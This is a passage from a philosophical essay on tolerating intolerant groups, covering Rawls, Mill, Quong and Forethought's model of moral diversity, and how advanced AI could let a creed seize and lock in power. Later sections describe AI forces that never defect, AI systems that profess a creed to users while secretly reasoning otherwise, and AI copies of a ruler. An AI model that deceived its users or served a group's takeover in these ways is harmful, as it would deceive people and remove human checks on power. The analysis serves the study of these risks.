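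Rawls wrote only a few sentences about what to do with unreasonable doctrines, which Pennanen collects in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*. In one of them Rawls says that society has to contain such doctrines "like war and disease", to keep them from destroying just institutions, but he never explains what containing them involves. Fumagalli points out that the comparison allows two readings, since people try both to prevent wars and diseases from breaking out and to stop them from spreading. Most of Rawls's followers adopt the second reading. The first would allow governments to act against a doctrine while it was still harmless, which would be a large change from section 35.

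A note to *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, a 1997 essay included in the expanded edition, suggests that Rawls intended no such change. There he says that how far a society tolerates unreasonable doctrines depends on the principles of justice and the kinds of actions they permit. In the main text, he writes that political liberalism "does not engage" people for whom politics is "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth". He means that they have no say in what counts as a fair justification for laws, but he does not say that they lose the protection of those laws.

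Rawls's fullest account of when a government may restrict speech is in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1982), reprinted as a chapter of *Political Liberalism*. He argues that a government may suppress political speech only in a "constitutional crisis of the requisite kind", when free institutions can neither operate effectively nor take the steps they need to preserve themselves. Suppressing political speech suspends democracy at least in part, so an emergency is not enough to justify it, even a war or a threat to the survival of the state. The United States held free elections during its civil war, between 1862 and 1864, and Rawls concludes that it was not in a constitutional crisis then and has never been in one since. He suspects that a country with a vigorous democratic tradition need never have one unless an outside force overwhelms it.

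On this view, it hardly matters whether speech is dangerous. Rawls imagines a democracy, locked in a military rivalry with an autocratic power, whose citizens debate whether to give up the use of nuclear weapons on principle. He argues that they must be free to discuss this precisely because the decision could be disastrous. He also defends the speech of people who advocate revolution. They give reasons for it, so a government that silences them also suppresses discussion of whether its institutions are just. He therefore rejects a formula American judges once used, which multiplied the gravity of an evil by its probability to decide whether it justified a restriction. That formula could justify restricting speech over an unlikely danger if the danger were large enough.

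The 1982 rule looks stricter than section 35, which requires only a reasonable belief in danger. The two are compatible if they apply to different liberties. A government with good evidence of a plot could close a sect's training camps under section 35 but would still have no right to ban its newspaper while Parliament and the courts were working normally. Rawls does not draw this line himself, but it would fit his insistence that political speech has a special place.

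In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extends toleration to relations between countries. Liberal peoples should tolerate what he calls decent societies, which may have an official religion and no equal vote, as long as they respect basic human rights and do not attack their neighbours. They need not tolerate outlaw states, which refuse to accept these limits and treat their own interests as reason enough for war. Refusing toleration mostly means criticism, pressure and sanctions. Rawls permits war in self-defence, and forcible intervention only against grave violations of human rights. He also thinks liberal peoples should keep some nuclear weapons while outlaw states exist, to deter them and prevent them from acquiring their own.

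The last remark goes further than anything Rawls says about a domestic sect, since he would deny a state a dangerous capacity before the state could use it. The difference is defensible because an outlaw state has shown by its conduct that it rejects the common rules, and no police force has authority over it. A sect lives under laws that its government can enforce, and Rawls assumes throughout that the government will remain able to enforce them.

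### Whether free institutions win over the militant

Medina (2010), in *Militant Intolerant People*, calls Rawls's expectation that intolerance will fade "empirically dubious" and doubts the psychology behind it. A group whose message finds no audience may stay on the fringe, and its isolation may radicalise it further. He adds that some members of such groups accept peaceful coexistence only as a *modus vivendi*, a truce they will keep until they think they can win. Rawls also distinguishes a truce from principled support, and he agrees that a truce can collapse when the balance of forces changes. Lewis's treaty of toleration could collapse in the same way.

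Medina's historical evidence is the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, where extremists of the left and right freely advocated ending democracy and competed for power. Rawls attributes Weimar's fall to the traditional elites' failure to support it, but Medina thinks this leaves out the extremists. Both explanations could be true, since a movement can destroy a constitution more easily when judges and generals have little desire to defend it. Medina grants that neither republic had a long democratic tradition. Rawls's prediction concerns societies whose institutions are already just and whose citizens largely support them, so the two cases count against relying on it in a new or divided democracy more than against the prediction itself. That is still a serious limitation, because no society has ever fully met his description.

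Another of Medina's objections has more force against a doctrinal movement. Rawls, following Locke, assumes that people turn to revolution only after suffering serious injustice for a long time, when they see no other remedy. Medina replies that the leaders of revolutionary and terrorist groups are often not those who have suffered most, and may act on false beliefs about who is oppressing whom. If a movement wants power because its creed requires it, a government cannot satisfy it by removing grievances.

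Medina also finds a tension in what Rawls says about speech. Rawls accepts the American rule that a state may punish advocacy of force when it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it, but he also says that only a constitutional crisis can justify restricting political speech. The two claims conflict only if an order to a waiting mob counts as protected political speech. Rawls seems to regard such incitement as unprotected and to apply the crisis rule only to protected speech. Medina's practical worry remains, because a preacher can praise martyrdom for years without inciting anything imminent, and some of his listeners may eventually act. Medina prefers the American courts' practice of weighing free speech against other constitutional values, which in his view has brought the country through several wars without the permanent loss of its freedoms.

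McKinnon (2013), in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, asks what attitude a state should take toward intolerant groups before they endanger liberty. The political theorist Peter Jones had argued that a liberal state does not really tolerate anyone, because it is neutral between its citizens' ways of life and so has no objection to set aside. McKinnon answers with an invented country called Liberalia, where some men wear bowler hats for religious reasons. A group of "milliners" wants the law to make every man wear one, and a group of "secularists" wants the law to forbid it. Neither group has violated anyone's rights, but both reject the principles that let people of different faiths live together. Liberalia's stability depends on most citizens supporting those principles for moral reasons, so that they would keep supporting them even if they became strong enough to impose their own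 views.

McKinnon concludes that the authorities may legitimately oppose what some milliners and secularists do. They could interfere but refrain because nobody's rights are at stake. This is toleration in the full sense, since the authorities both object and have a reason for restraint. It also avoids an awkward implication of strict neutrality, that a government seemingly could not publicly oppose a plan to abolish everyone else's religion. On McKinnon's view, the state can declare its opposition and teach the opposite in its schools while leaving the milliners alone.

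### Acting before there is a crisis

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who has developed Rawls's later theory, would allow the state to do more. He uses "containment" for policies whose main purpose is to stop the spread of ideas that reject the freedom and equality of citizens. His examples are limits on hate speech and state interference with parents who want schools to teach their children that some citizens are inferior. He does not count police preventing a Ku Klux Klan lynching as containment, because they are enforcing ordinary rights. As Pennanen explains, Quong thinks that unreasonable citizens keep all the normal rights of citizenship but that these rights do not protect their pursuit of unreasonable aims. In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets proclaiming that other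 citizens lack equal standing. He compares them to people who claim a right to steal because their victims' interests do not matter.

The comparison is doubtful, because a thief takes something from his victim, while a marcher may violate no one's rights. Steiner argues in *Unreasonableness and Rights* that if the law may forbid some unreasonable conduct, it may do so because the conduct violates rights that people have independently, and that its unreasonableness adds nothing to the justification. Pennanen reports a related criticism by Matt Sleat. A group deciding how to divide a cake fairly can ignore the person who wants the whole cake, but this does not yet explain why the group may force him to accept the division.

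Quong still accepts a strong presumption against interference and requires a real threat to stability before the state infringes basic rights, noting that many governments have abused such powers against their opponents. Reclusive groups such as the Amish would have little to fear as long as they stayed out of politics. Pennanen replies that officials may be unable to tell whether a threat is real, and that the category of unreasonable views is very wide. He cites Martha Nussbaum, who argues that major religions may fail Rawls's more theoretical tests of reasonableness even though their members respect their fellow citizens, so a rule aimed at neo-Nazis could also apply to many churches.

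Badano and Nuti, in *Under Pressure* (2018), agree with Quong that the state may restrict rights in an extreme case, such as when a fully mobilised group has the power and the intention to overthrow essential parts of the constitution. But they argue that the state should try gentler measures before then. On their view, a society that sets a high threshold for restricting rights, and then does nothing while an unreasonable movement approaches it, does not really take those rights seriously, because it is letting itself drift towards having to infringe them.

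Badano and Nuti put most of their hope in ordinary citizens, who they say have a "duty of pressure" to argue with relatives, friends and colleagues who hold unreasonable views. Citizens may use rhetoric as well as evidence, for example by comparing the treatment of a local minority with an injustice that the other person already condemns. They need not argue at every opportunity, but those who hardly ever do are at fault. Badano and Nuti developed the idea with supporters of right-wing populist parties in mind. Many of these supporters think they are defending liberal values, so their friends can appeal to those values. Badano and Nuti do not claim that the same approach would work on white supremacists who openly want to overthrow the liberal order.

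The state might instead threaten to restrict a group's rights, hoping that the threat alone would keep its members in line. Badano and Nuti think such a threat would more probably backfire. They cite research on white supremacist groups in the United States whose members mobilised because they felt that the state and mainstream society had rejected them. This also complicates Medina's argument, because if isolation radicalises people, a government has to compare the isolation of being unpopular with the isolation of being outlawed, which is usually worse.

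Fumagalli warns that any policy of containing such groups only in an emergency may come too late, because their supporters may by then be too committed to respond to special measures. Putting up with public disapproval may have become part of who they are. The measures also show the whole population that the state can suspend its duty to justify itself to everyone equally, so people who were never the target may trust it less. Fumagalli therefore wants the measures to be temporary and to affect as few people as possible, and notes that many of the speech restrictions governments introduced after the attacks of September 2001 became permanent.

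All these proposals assume that someone reliable can do the containing. According to a University of York page on Badano and Nuti's later work, theories of democratic self-defence have trouble with countries where illiberal politicians already hold important offices. If such a government had the power to contain unreasonable citizens, it would use that power against its critics. This is one reason Badano and Nuti give so much of the work to citizens, parties and city governments.

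### The example community in Rawls's terms

In the example community of half a million, the adults who share the creed have no title to complain if the country suppresses them. The children, who have renounced nothing, can complain, as can any adults who privately doubt the creed. The neighbours can also complain on grounds of justice, because the members have obeyed the law and the constitution is so far secure. Section 35 fully protects the community for now, and the crisis rule protects its sermons even more firmly, because the country's parliament, courts and newspapers can still do their work.

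The stabilising forces might well succeed if the community had no AI systems. Its members pay taxes, use the same hospitals as everyone else, and presumably have colleagues and cousins outside the creed. Over two or three generations, many of them could come to think of the constitution as theirs, and they might still recite the plan to abolish all other creeds on holy days but no longer intend to carry it out. The community's size would not trouble Rawls, because 1% of the population is too few to impose its will immediately and its membership is not growing.

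The community's AI systems may be improving quickly, though, and the stabilising forces do not slow this kind of growth. New machines do not have the divided loyalties of new converts. If the systems became able to do the work of an army and a police force within a few years, the community would go from harmless to dominant with little change in its members and none in their beliefs. Rawls's exception covers this case as long as growth includes growth in power. He would then say that the country faces a practical dilemma, and that the right decision depends on the circumstances.

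The sermons show what the members intend, but the country does not know what their machines can do. If some engineers think the systems will be able to overpower the state in two years and others say twenty, the forecast fails the test of section 34 because it does not rest on uncontroversial methods. The country could wait for better evidence, as Rawls would normally advise. But if the systems improve suddenly enough, the first evidence that everybody accepts might be the takeover itself. Rawls saw that a sect could grow strong too quickly for persuasion to work, but he did not consider that it might also do so before there was agreed evidence of the danger. The crisis rule has the same gap, since it permits restrictions only once free institutions can no longer protect themselves by ordinary means.

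Quong's theory would let the state act sooner, but on an awkward basis. Running a powerful AI system is presumably an ordinary liberty, which the community would forfeit because of what it wants to use the system for. A rival community with the same systems and similar aims would keep them if its clergy didn't discuss those aims publicly. Badano and Nuti's gentler measures are worth trying in either case, although members who openly reject equal freedom share few political assumptions with their neighbours. Arguments from fellow believers who read the scriptures differently would probably work better, but would need time.

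Rawls's proposals for limiting the political influence of money suggest a more promising approach. He worried that private wealth turns into political power, and he wanted property to be widely spread and campaign contributions limited so that citizens would have roughly equal political influence. In the 1982 essay he allows such regulations if they do not restrict the content of speech, place no undue burden on any political group, and are designed to secure that equality. A limit on how much AI capacity any private group may control could meet these conditions if it applied equally to the community, its rivals and large companies. Officials could enforce it without deciding whose creed was unreasonable or proving that anyone was planning a coup, but they would need to be able to find the machines and measure what they can do. Somebody would also have to apply the same limit to the state.

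## When moral diversity is the reason for toleration

Rawls does not let a government restrict one group's liberty on the grounds that other people would gain more than the group would lose. People who defend toleration for the sake of moral diversity, the variety of value systems among those with some power over the future, have to weigh gains and losses this way. They want society to tolerate creeds it dislikes because one of them may be right where everyone else is wrong. If a creed is intolerant, they have to weigh the chance that it is right against the danger it poses to all the others.

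### Mill's case for hearing false and dogmatic opinions

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that suppressing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false. If it is true, people lose the chance to correct an error, and a censor who denies that it could be true is claiming to be infallible. Mill's example of a fallible censor is Marcus Aurelius, a humane and learned emperor who persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed they would dissolve Roman society.

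Mill thought it more common for opposing doctrines to share the truth between them than for one to be true and the other false. When educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation without reservation, Rousseau attacked it. Mill thought Rousseau was on the whole further from the truth than his opponents, but credited him with truths they lacked, such as the worth of a simple life. In Mill's view, even an entirely false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer objections forget the grounds for their beliefs. They also need to hear an objection from someone who believes it, since a teacher who reports it secondhand will not put it at its strongest.

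This argument applies to dogmatic opponents as well as thoughtful ones. Mill admits that free discussion often makes sectarians more stubborn, but he thinks it benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", who hears both sides and can learn from each. A preacher who will never change his mind can still improve his audience's thinking, as long as they remain free to listen to others.

Mill thought that persecution could defeat truth. He said that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought truth's real advantage is that later generations can keep rediscovering it until nobody manages to suppress it. That is some comfort if every regime eventually falls, but under lock-in, a regime that nobody could dislodge could suppress every rediscovery.

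### Diversity as insurance, and moral trade

Recent writers extend Mill's argument from opinions to moral temperaments. *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (Nguyen and Bailey 2025), an outline of a draft paper, suggests that a society is more likely to reach the correct moral outcome if it contains both warriors for justice and kind, empathetic people. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, so on this view a society that preserves several is less likely to lose everything if the popular ones are mistaken.

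The insurance would be unnecessary if everyone were going to agree in the end. Forethought reports in *Convergence and Compromise* that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. Forethought doubts that people will converge like this. People today agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and they may disagree much more once they have plenty of both.

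Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church had endorsed polygamy as a religious practice, but in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A dictator might also learn what was best and not care.

If people's values do not converge, a minority with the right values can still achieve a great deal through moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something that matters less to them. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. Similarly, most people might want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the few took the distant galaxies, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted.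 The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Convergence and Compromise*, once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Trade works best between views that Forethought calls "resource-compatible", meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. Trade achieves much less when each side wants all the resources for a different purpose. It can also do harm if one side makes threats, such as threatening to torture animals unless someone who cares about them pays. And if only a few people hold power, trade may leave out the right values altogether, because perhaps none of those people will hold those values.

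### How many powerholders are best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how much diversity gives the best chance of a near-best future. It measures diversity by the number of powerholders, the people who collectively shape the future after advanced AI arrives. It assumes that any two powerholders differ about as much as two random people alive today.

The model has four types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" hold the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to realise them. "Rivals" are equally ambitious but want something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the most common type, care little about anything beyond the Milky Way. "Destroyers" want something that would ruin the future for everyone else, or are reckless enough to risk ruining it.

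In the basic version there are no destroyers, and humanity auctions off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby, while bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. Forethought scores the result by the fraction that bodhisattvas get, where 1 is the best achievable future, so one bodhisattva and three rivals would score 0.25. Adding powerholders helps at first because each one might be a bodhisattva. Once there are plenty of both bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

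Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those who would do so start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives an estimate that between 1 in a million and 1 in 4 people are bodhisattvas. Destroyers might be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 people, and a single one reduces the score to zero.

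Let p, q and d be the proportions of bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers in the population, and N the number of powerholders. If each powerholder is an independent draw from the population, then:

expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

The first term in the square brackets is the chance of having no destroyer, and the second is the chance that everyone is an easygoer, in which case nobody aims at the best future. Suppose that bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people and destroyers are 1 in 100,000. With 10,000 powerholders, there is a 90% chance of having no destroyer and a 12% chance of having only easygoers. In the 78% of cases with no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival, bodhisattvas get half of the distant resources on average, so the expected value is about 0.39. With 1,000 powerholders it is only 0.09, because usually nobody pursues the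 best future. With 100,000 it is 0.18, because there is a 63% chance of at least one destroyer. The expected value is highest with about 15,000 powerholders.

Forethought adds two further benefits of having many powerholders. The first is that they can agree to fund moral public goods, which everyone values a little but less than their own projects. If people value a unit spent on the shared good a thousandth as much as one spent on their own projects, an agreement that everyone will contribute becomes worthwhile at 1,000 people, because each gets a thousand units of the shared good for giving up one. Forethought thinks the ratio could be as low as one in a million, so this benefit might keep growing up to a million powerholders.

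The second benefit is better reflection. A lone ruler may be surrounded by flatterers, but ten to a hundred powerholders who disagree can challenge one another. A larger group is also more likely to include a "champion" for a rare value system that contains an insight everyone else has missed.

Weighing these considerations together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. It gives the destroyers less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could ruin everything. It cautions that the result is very sensitive to its guesses and that the true optimum is probably higher, partly because its model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power.

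The assumption of independent draws is a more serious problem for any real group. People who seize power together usually have similar backgrounds, so a hundred officials from one government might add little more variety than a few strangers would. The half a million members of the example community likewise share one creed. They probably disagree about much else, and some may privately doubt the creed, but they provide far fewer than half a million independent chances of finding the right values.

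### If a rival takes everything

The auction assumes that rivals will accept a share. A rival with intolerant values would not accept one if it could take the rest. The table below uses the same proportions as before but assumes that some or all rivals take everything whenever they are among the powerholders, leaving nothing for bodhisattvas.

| Powerholders | Rivals accept their share | One rival in ten takes everything | Every rival takes everything |
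|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |

Whether rivals take everything matters little with 1,000 powerholders, because there is probably no rival among them, but it matters a great deal with 100,000, because a rival is almost certain to be present. If every rival takes everything, the best number of powerholders falls to about 6,500, with an expected value of only 0.23.

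Competition for the whole prize would not by itself lower the average. If each bodhisattva and each rival had the same chance of getting everything, the expected value would be the same as if they shared, though most people would rather have half for certain than toss a coin for all of it. The average falls because rivals are willing to seize what bodhisattvas would leave to others. This is a numerical version of the paradox of tolerance, and it arises only if rivals can seize what they want.

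Reducing the number of powerholders is therefore a poor remedy. With 10,000 powerholders, preventing seizures would raise the expected value from 0.21 to 0.39, which is better than changing their number could achieve while seizures remained possible.

A society might instead try to keep the dangerous rivals out of power, but Forethought notes that rivals and bodhisattvas have a lot in common. Both care about distant galaxies and want vast resources for what they believe in. Suppose every rival would take everything, and officials replace anyone who looks too zealous with an easygoer. Replacing nine-tenths of the rivals and half of the bodhisattvas would raise the expected value with 10,000 powerholders from 0.21 to 0.32. If officials could not tell the two apart and replaced nine-tenths of both, the expected value would fall to 0.08. With 100,000 powerholders, even this crude screening would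 help, because without it at least one rival would almost certainly take everything.

### Whether fanatics contribute to reflection

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026) offers one way to identify the people to worry about. It defines ideological fanaticism by three characteristics: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each is a matter of degree, and the most dangerous fanatics have high levels of all three. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence.

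The essay classifies eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 as largely driven by fanaticism, and attributes 69% of the deaths from mass violence in its data to fanatics. It acknowledges that such classifications are debatable. In a comment below the essay, one reader objects that the Mongols conquered much of Asia without considering their enemies evil, and that their early empire tolerated many religions, which suggests that conquerors need not be fanatics.

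An intolerant value system also doesn't have to be fanatical. The example community is sure of its creed, but it may think its neighbours misguided rather than evil and hope to abolish their creeds without hurting anyone. It would then have only one of the three characteristics of fanaticism.

The essay discusses the long reflection and similar proposals for deliberation among people with many different values. It accepts that a wide range of views usually improves such deliberation, but argues that fanatics are an exception because they are already certain, and so want to lock in their present values and eliminate dissent.

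More knowledge might not change fanatics, because they may not think it should. Some people hope AI could serve the wishes its users would have if they knew more and were closer to the people they want to be. An AI that did this could make a fanatic worse, because he may want to be more devout and unwavering.

The essay also argues that fanatics obstruct moral trade. Their demands are often incompatible with everyone else's. For example, no compromise could satisfy both a Nazi who wants to eliminate the Jews and the Jews themselves. Fanatics may also see compromise as a betrayal of sacred values. Many condemn a huge range of harmless activities (the essay mentions an Islamist study group in Saudi Arabia in the 1990s that banned watching the Smurfs), so they would object to most of the futures other people might want.

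Mill's point about bystanders partly answers the argument about reflection, because other people can learn from a fanatic who learns nothing himself. But participants in a long reflection would also help decide what happens, and bystanders who learn from a fanatic's speech gain nothing more from his vote. The essay says that a process could include many voices while limiting the outcomes they can bring about, for example through a constitution.

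The argument about trade works against people who regard all compromise as betrayal. But incompatibility is too broad a reason for excluding people from power. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie and Bob, who agree that worship is important but worship different gods. They would gain less from trading with each other than with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Yet Annie and Bob might both be entirely peaceful. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are most valuable could have the same difficulty.

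### How many fanatics there are

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a highly uncertain estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. It uses support for ideological violence as the best proxy for fanaticism. The total includes perhaps 200–250 million Christian fundamentalists, 400 million radical Muslims, 50–400 million extreme ethno-nationalists and 5–50 million revolutionary communists, adjusted for overlap.

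The components measure different things. The essay extrapolates from a 2008–09 survey that about 100 million of the Christians are Africans who think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. Another 50 million are Americans who agree that Christians have a God-given task to rule every part of their country's life, a statement that does not mention violence. Some of these Americans may mean only that Christians should vote and run for office.

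The estimate for Muslims starts from about 350 million who support the death penalty for leaving Islam, according to a 2013 survey that did not cover Saudi Arabia or Iran. In the same research, about 150 million said suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified. Using that question instead would cut the estimate by more than half. In surveys between 2001 and 2007, 7% of Muslims called the September 11 attacks completely justified, and about 37% thought them at least partly justified. The range for ethno-nationalists is even wider, with the upper figure eight times the lower.

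The essay cites an independent estimate close to its own figure. Based on Gallup polling from 2008–10, about 760 million adults thought attacks on civilians by individuals or small groups were sometimes justified. This supports the claim that many people endorse some political violence. But accepting violence in some circumstances is a much weaker condition than having all three characteristics of a fanatic.

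The essay also reports an online survey about extreme punishment in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The analysis includes 1,084 of the 3,082 adults who took part. The rest failed attention checks, gave no valid age, did not report answering honestly, or gave badly contradictory answers about what proportion of humanity deserves extreme happiness or endless pain. One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

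The essay counts people as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the most evil people, and said at least 1% of humanity deserves it. Between 11% and 14% met this standard in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

In Pakistan, 51% of the people in the analysis agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "forever" and only 10.5% met all three conditions, so the result varies by a factor of five depending on the standard chosen. These figures cover only the 13% of Pakistani participants who passed the checks. According to the essay, the samples do not represent their countries, the questions may mean different things in translation, and people answering quickly for money may just have been expressing disapproval of evil. Agreement with creating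 hell correlated only modestly (0.26 to 0.37) with answers to the survey's questions about fanaticism. The survey is some evidence that cruel wishes are common, but it does not show how many people would act on them or would want to abolish other creeds.

If every fanatic were able to seize everything, even the lower estimate of 6% would greatly change the results of Forethought's model. A random selection of 100 powerholders would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of containing no fanatics, and with 10,000 the chance would be negligible. No number of powerholders could then preserve much value. Fanatics have lived among other people for centuries without taking everything, so something besides their rarity must have stopped them. Anyone who wants to keep moral diversity needs to know whether it will continue to stop them.

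### Insight, power and equal standing

An intolerant creed can still contain something that its more tolerant neighbours need. The Puritans of Massachusetts hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661. In 1647 they had also required every town of fifty households to provide a teacher of reading and writing, partly so that people could read scripture for themselves. Suppressing the Puritans for their intolerance might have delayed the spread of public schooling. But other societies could adopt the schools without adopting the persecution or being governed by Puritans.

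This suggests keeping intolerant ideas alive without giving their holders power. Forethought thinks that some future powerholders might be "superreflectors", who would tell their AI systems to build the strongest case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people might do this, so a fairly large group would probably include at least one. If so, most creeds would not need living advocates to survive. The fanaticism essay similarly argues against removing hateful books such as *Mein Kampf* from AI training data, because a system that understands such ideas can better explain what is wrong with them.

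Mill would have worried that any argument for a creed nobody holds is second-hand. Superintelligent AI might partly solve this problem by stating the case better than any believer could. But people also practise a religion or a way of life, and outsiders may not see its value until they have watched someone live by it for years.

Forethought points out that people without power may also lack the AI systems to develop their ideas, may hesitate to press unpopular views on people they depend on, or may find that nobody takes them seriously. A ban on the example community's sermons would therefore lose more of what Mill valued than a limit on its AI systems would. But the limit would still make the community a weaker advocate for its own ideas.

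Diversity alone is too weak a reason for toleration. In the worked example, adding powerholders beyond 15,000 makes the future worse, yet nobody would conclude that a country of fifty million should take the vote away from nearly all its citizens. Forethought doesn't conclude this either, and says that its model leaves out fairness. The model omits the equal claim to shape their society that Scanlon thinks all citizens have. A believer whose opinions exactly match those of half a million fellow members has the same claim as the only follower of a dying philosophy.

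A fall in diversity does not cancel that claim. If every other small creed in the country had died out, the community's members and their neighbours would still owe each other equal freedom. Someone who tolerated the community only for its contribution to diversity would have to reconsider if its AI systems gave it the means to impose its creed. The calculation would then count against all half a million members, including those who had never used the systems.

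## Which checks on intolerant groups advanced AI could remove

Intolerant movements have lived alongside other groups for centuries, but hardly any have permanently eliminated their rivals. They needed soldiers, scientists, allies and heirs, many of whom turned out not to share their aims. Advanced AI could do much of the work that movements have needed other people to do. It would help some groups far more than others, because few organisations can build it and running it at scale is expensive.

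### What intolerant movements have needed from other people

A ruler who wants to impose a creed needs people willing to enforce it, and Popper noted that even the strongest tyrant has to make concessions to his police. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that some coups succeed because the army or security forces launch them or choose not to stop them. If the ruler's forces were AI systems that reliably shared his goals, they would do neither, and rebels would have to defeat them with no hope of persuading them to change sides.

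Popular protest has rarely removed the most extreme regimes, even though they depended on people's cooperation. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and that foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The need for willing people has probably done more to keep fanatics from gaining power than to remove them afterwards.

Movements also need experts, who can leave. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom helped the Allies defeat it. Russia has lost many skilled people since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Finnveden and his co-authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A movement with AGI could drive out its physicists and still have their skills. It would first have to obtain the AGI, perhaps by theft. The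 fanaticism essay notes that closed societies have often stolen technology from open ones and may try to steal the files that make up a trained AI model.

Dogma also makes a movement worse at understanding the world. The Nazi nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy had named it as the site of the final battle. Some regimes, such as the Soviet Union, limited the damage by letting specialists think freely about weapons. This carried its own risks, as Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became one of the state's best-known critics. The essay suggests that AI systems might profess the creed to their users while reasoning empirically in secret. A regime could then get good physics without relying on scientists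 who might become dissidents. But a leader who trusts a prophecy could still ignore good advice, so dogma would probably remain a partial handicap.

Fanatical movements make poor allies, because communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists from different countries tend to see one another as enemies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact. A group with enough AI labour would need fewer allies and might be able to trust those it had. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes treaties in which two countries design all their military and police AI to obey the agreement, and each verifies that the other has done so. Two movements that hated each other could divide a territory this way and rely on the bargain. They would first need a dependable way to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which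 nobody has yet.

Many attempts to impose a creed have ended because the ruler behind them died. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but after he died, the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of his monuments. AI might remove this check by leading to medicine that stops ageing, or by letting a ruler leave a successor exactly like himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

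The evidence on how much difference this would make is mixed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if rivals or rebels remove most dictators before they grow old, and only death removes the few who are secure.

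Finally, an intolerant group has to persuade each new generation to accept its creed, and Rawls's stabilising forces work largely through children. MacAskill expects most of the beings that people create after AGI to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose. He thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A zealot who feared his own future doubts might alter his mind so that no evidence could change his beliefs. These changes to human minds are the most speculative, because nobody has anything like this control over human brains. A community could get part of the same effect much sooner if AI systems did the jobs that its grown-up children would have done, because losing those children would then weaken it less.

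### The lock-in argument

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One of their examples is an institution that makes sure people revere a particular religion. They do not predict that anyone will build such an institution.

AGI could help an intolerant group preserve its founders' values. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world through their writing, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma they never considered. With AGI, founders could preserve a whole mind that understood their values, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system they had questioned about thousands of difficult cases. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing several copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of containing a particular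 error, the chance that most of them contain it is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. If the copies were kept in different parts of the world, some would survive any local disaster.

The institution would then need AI systems that reliably act on those values. Researchers call this the alignment problem and have not solved it. Finnveden and his co-authors think that people seeking lock-in would face an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and once these people had no competitors, they could use slow, expensive methods. They might also accept small differences between their values and the systems' values, since the alternative is handing power to generations of people whose values could differ far more.

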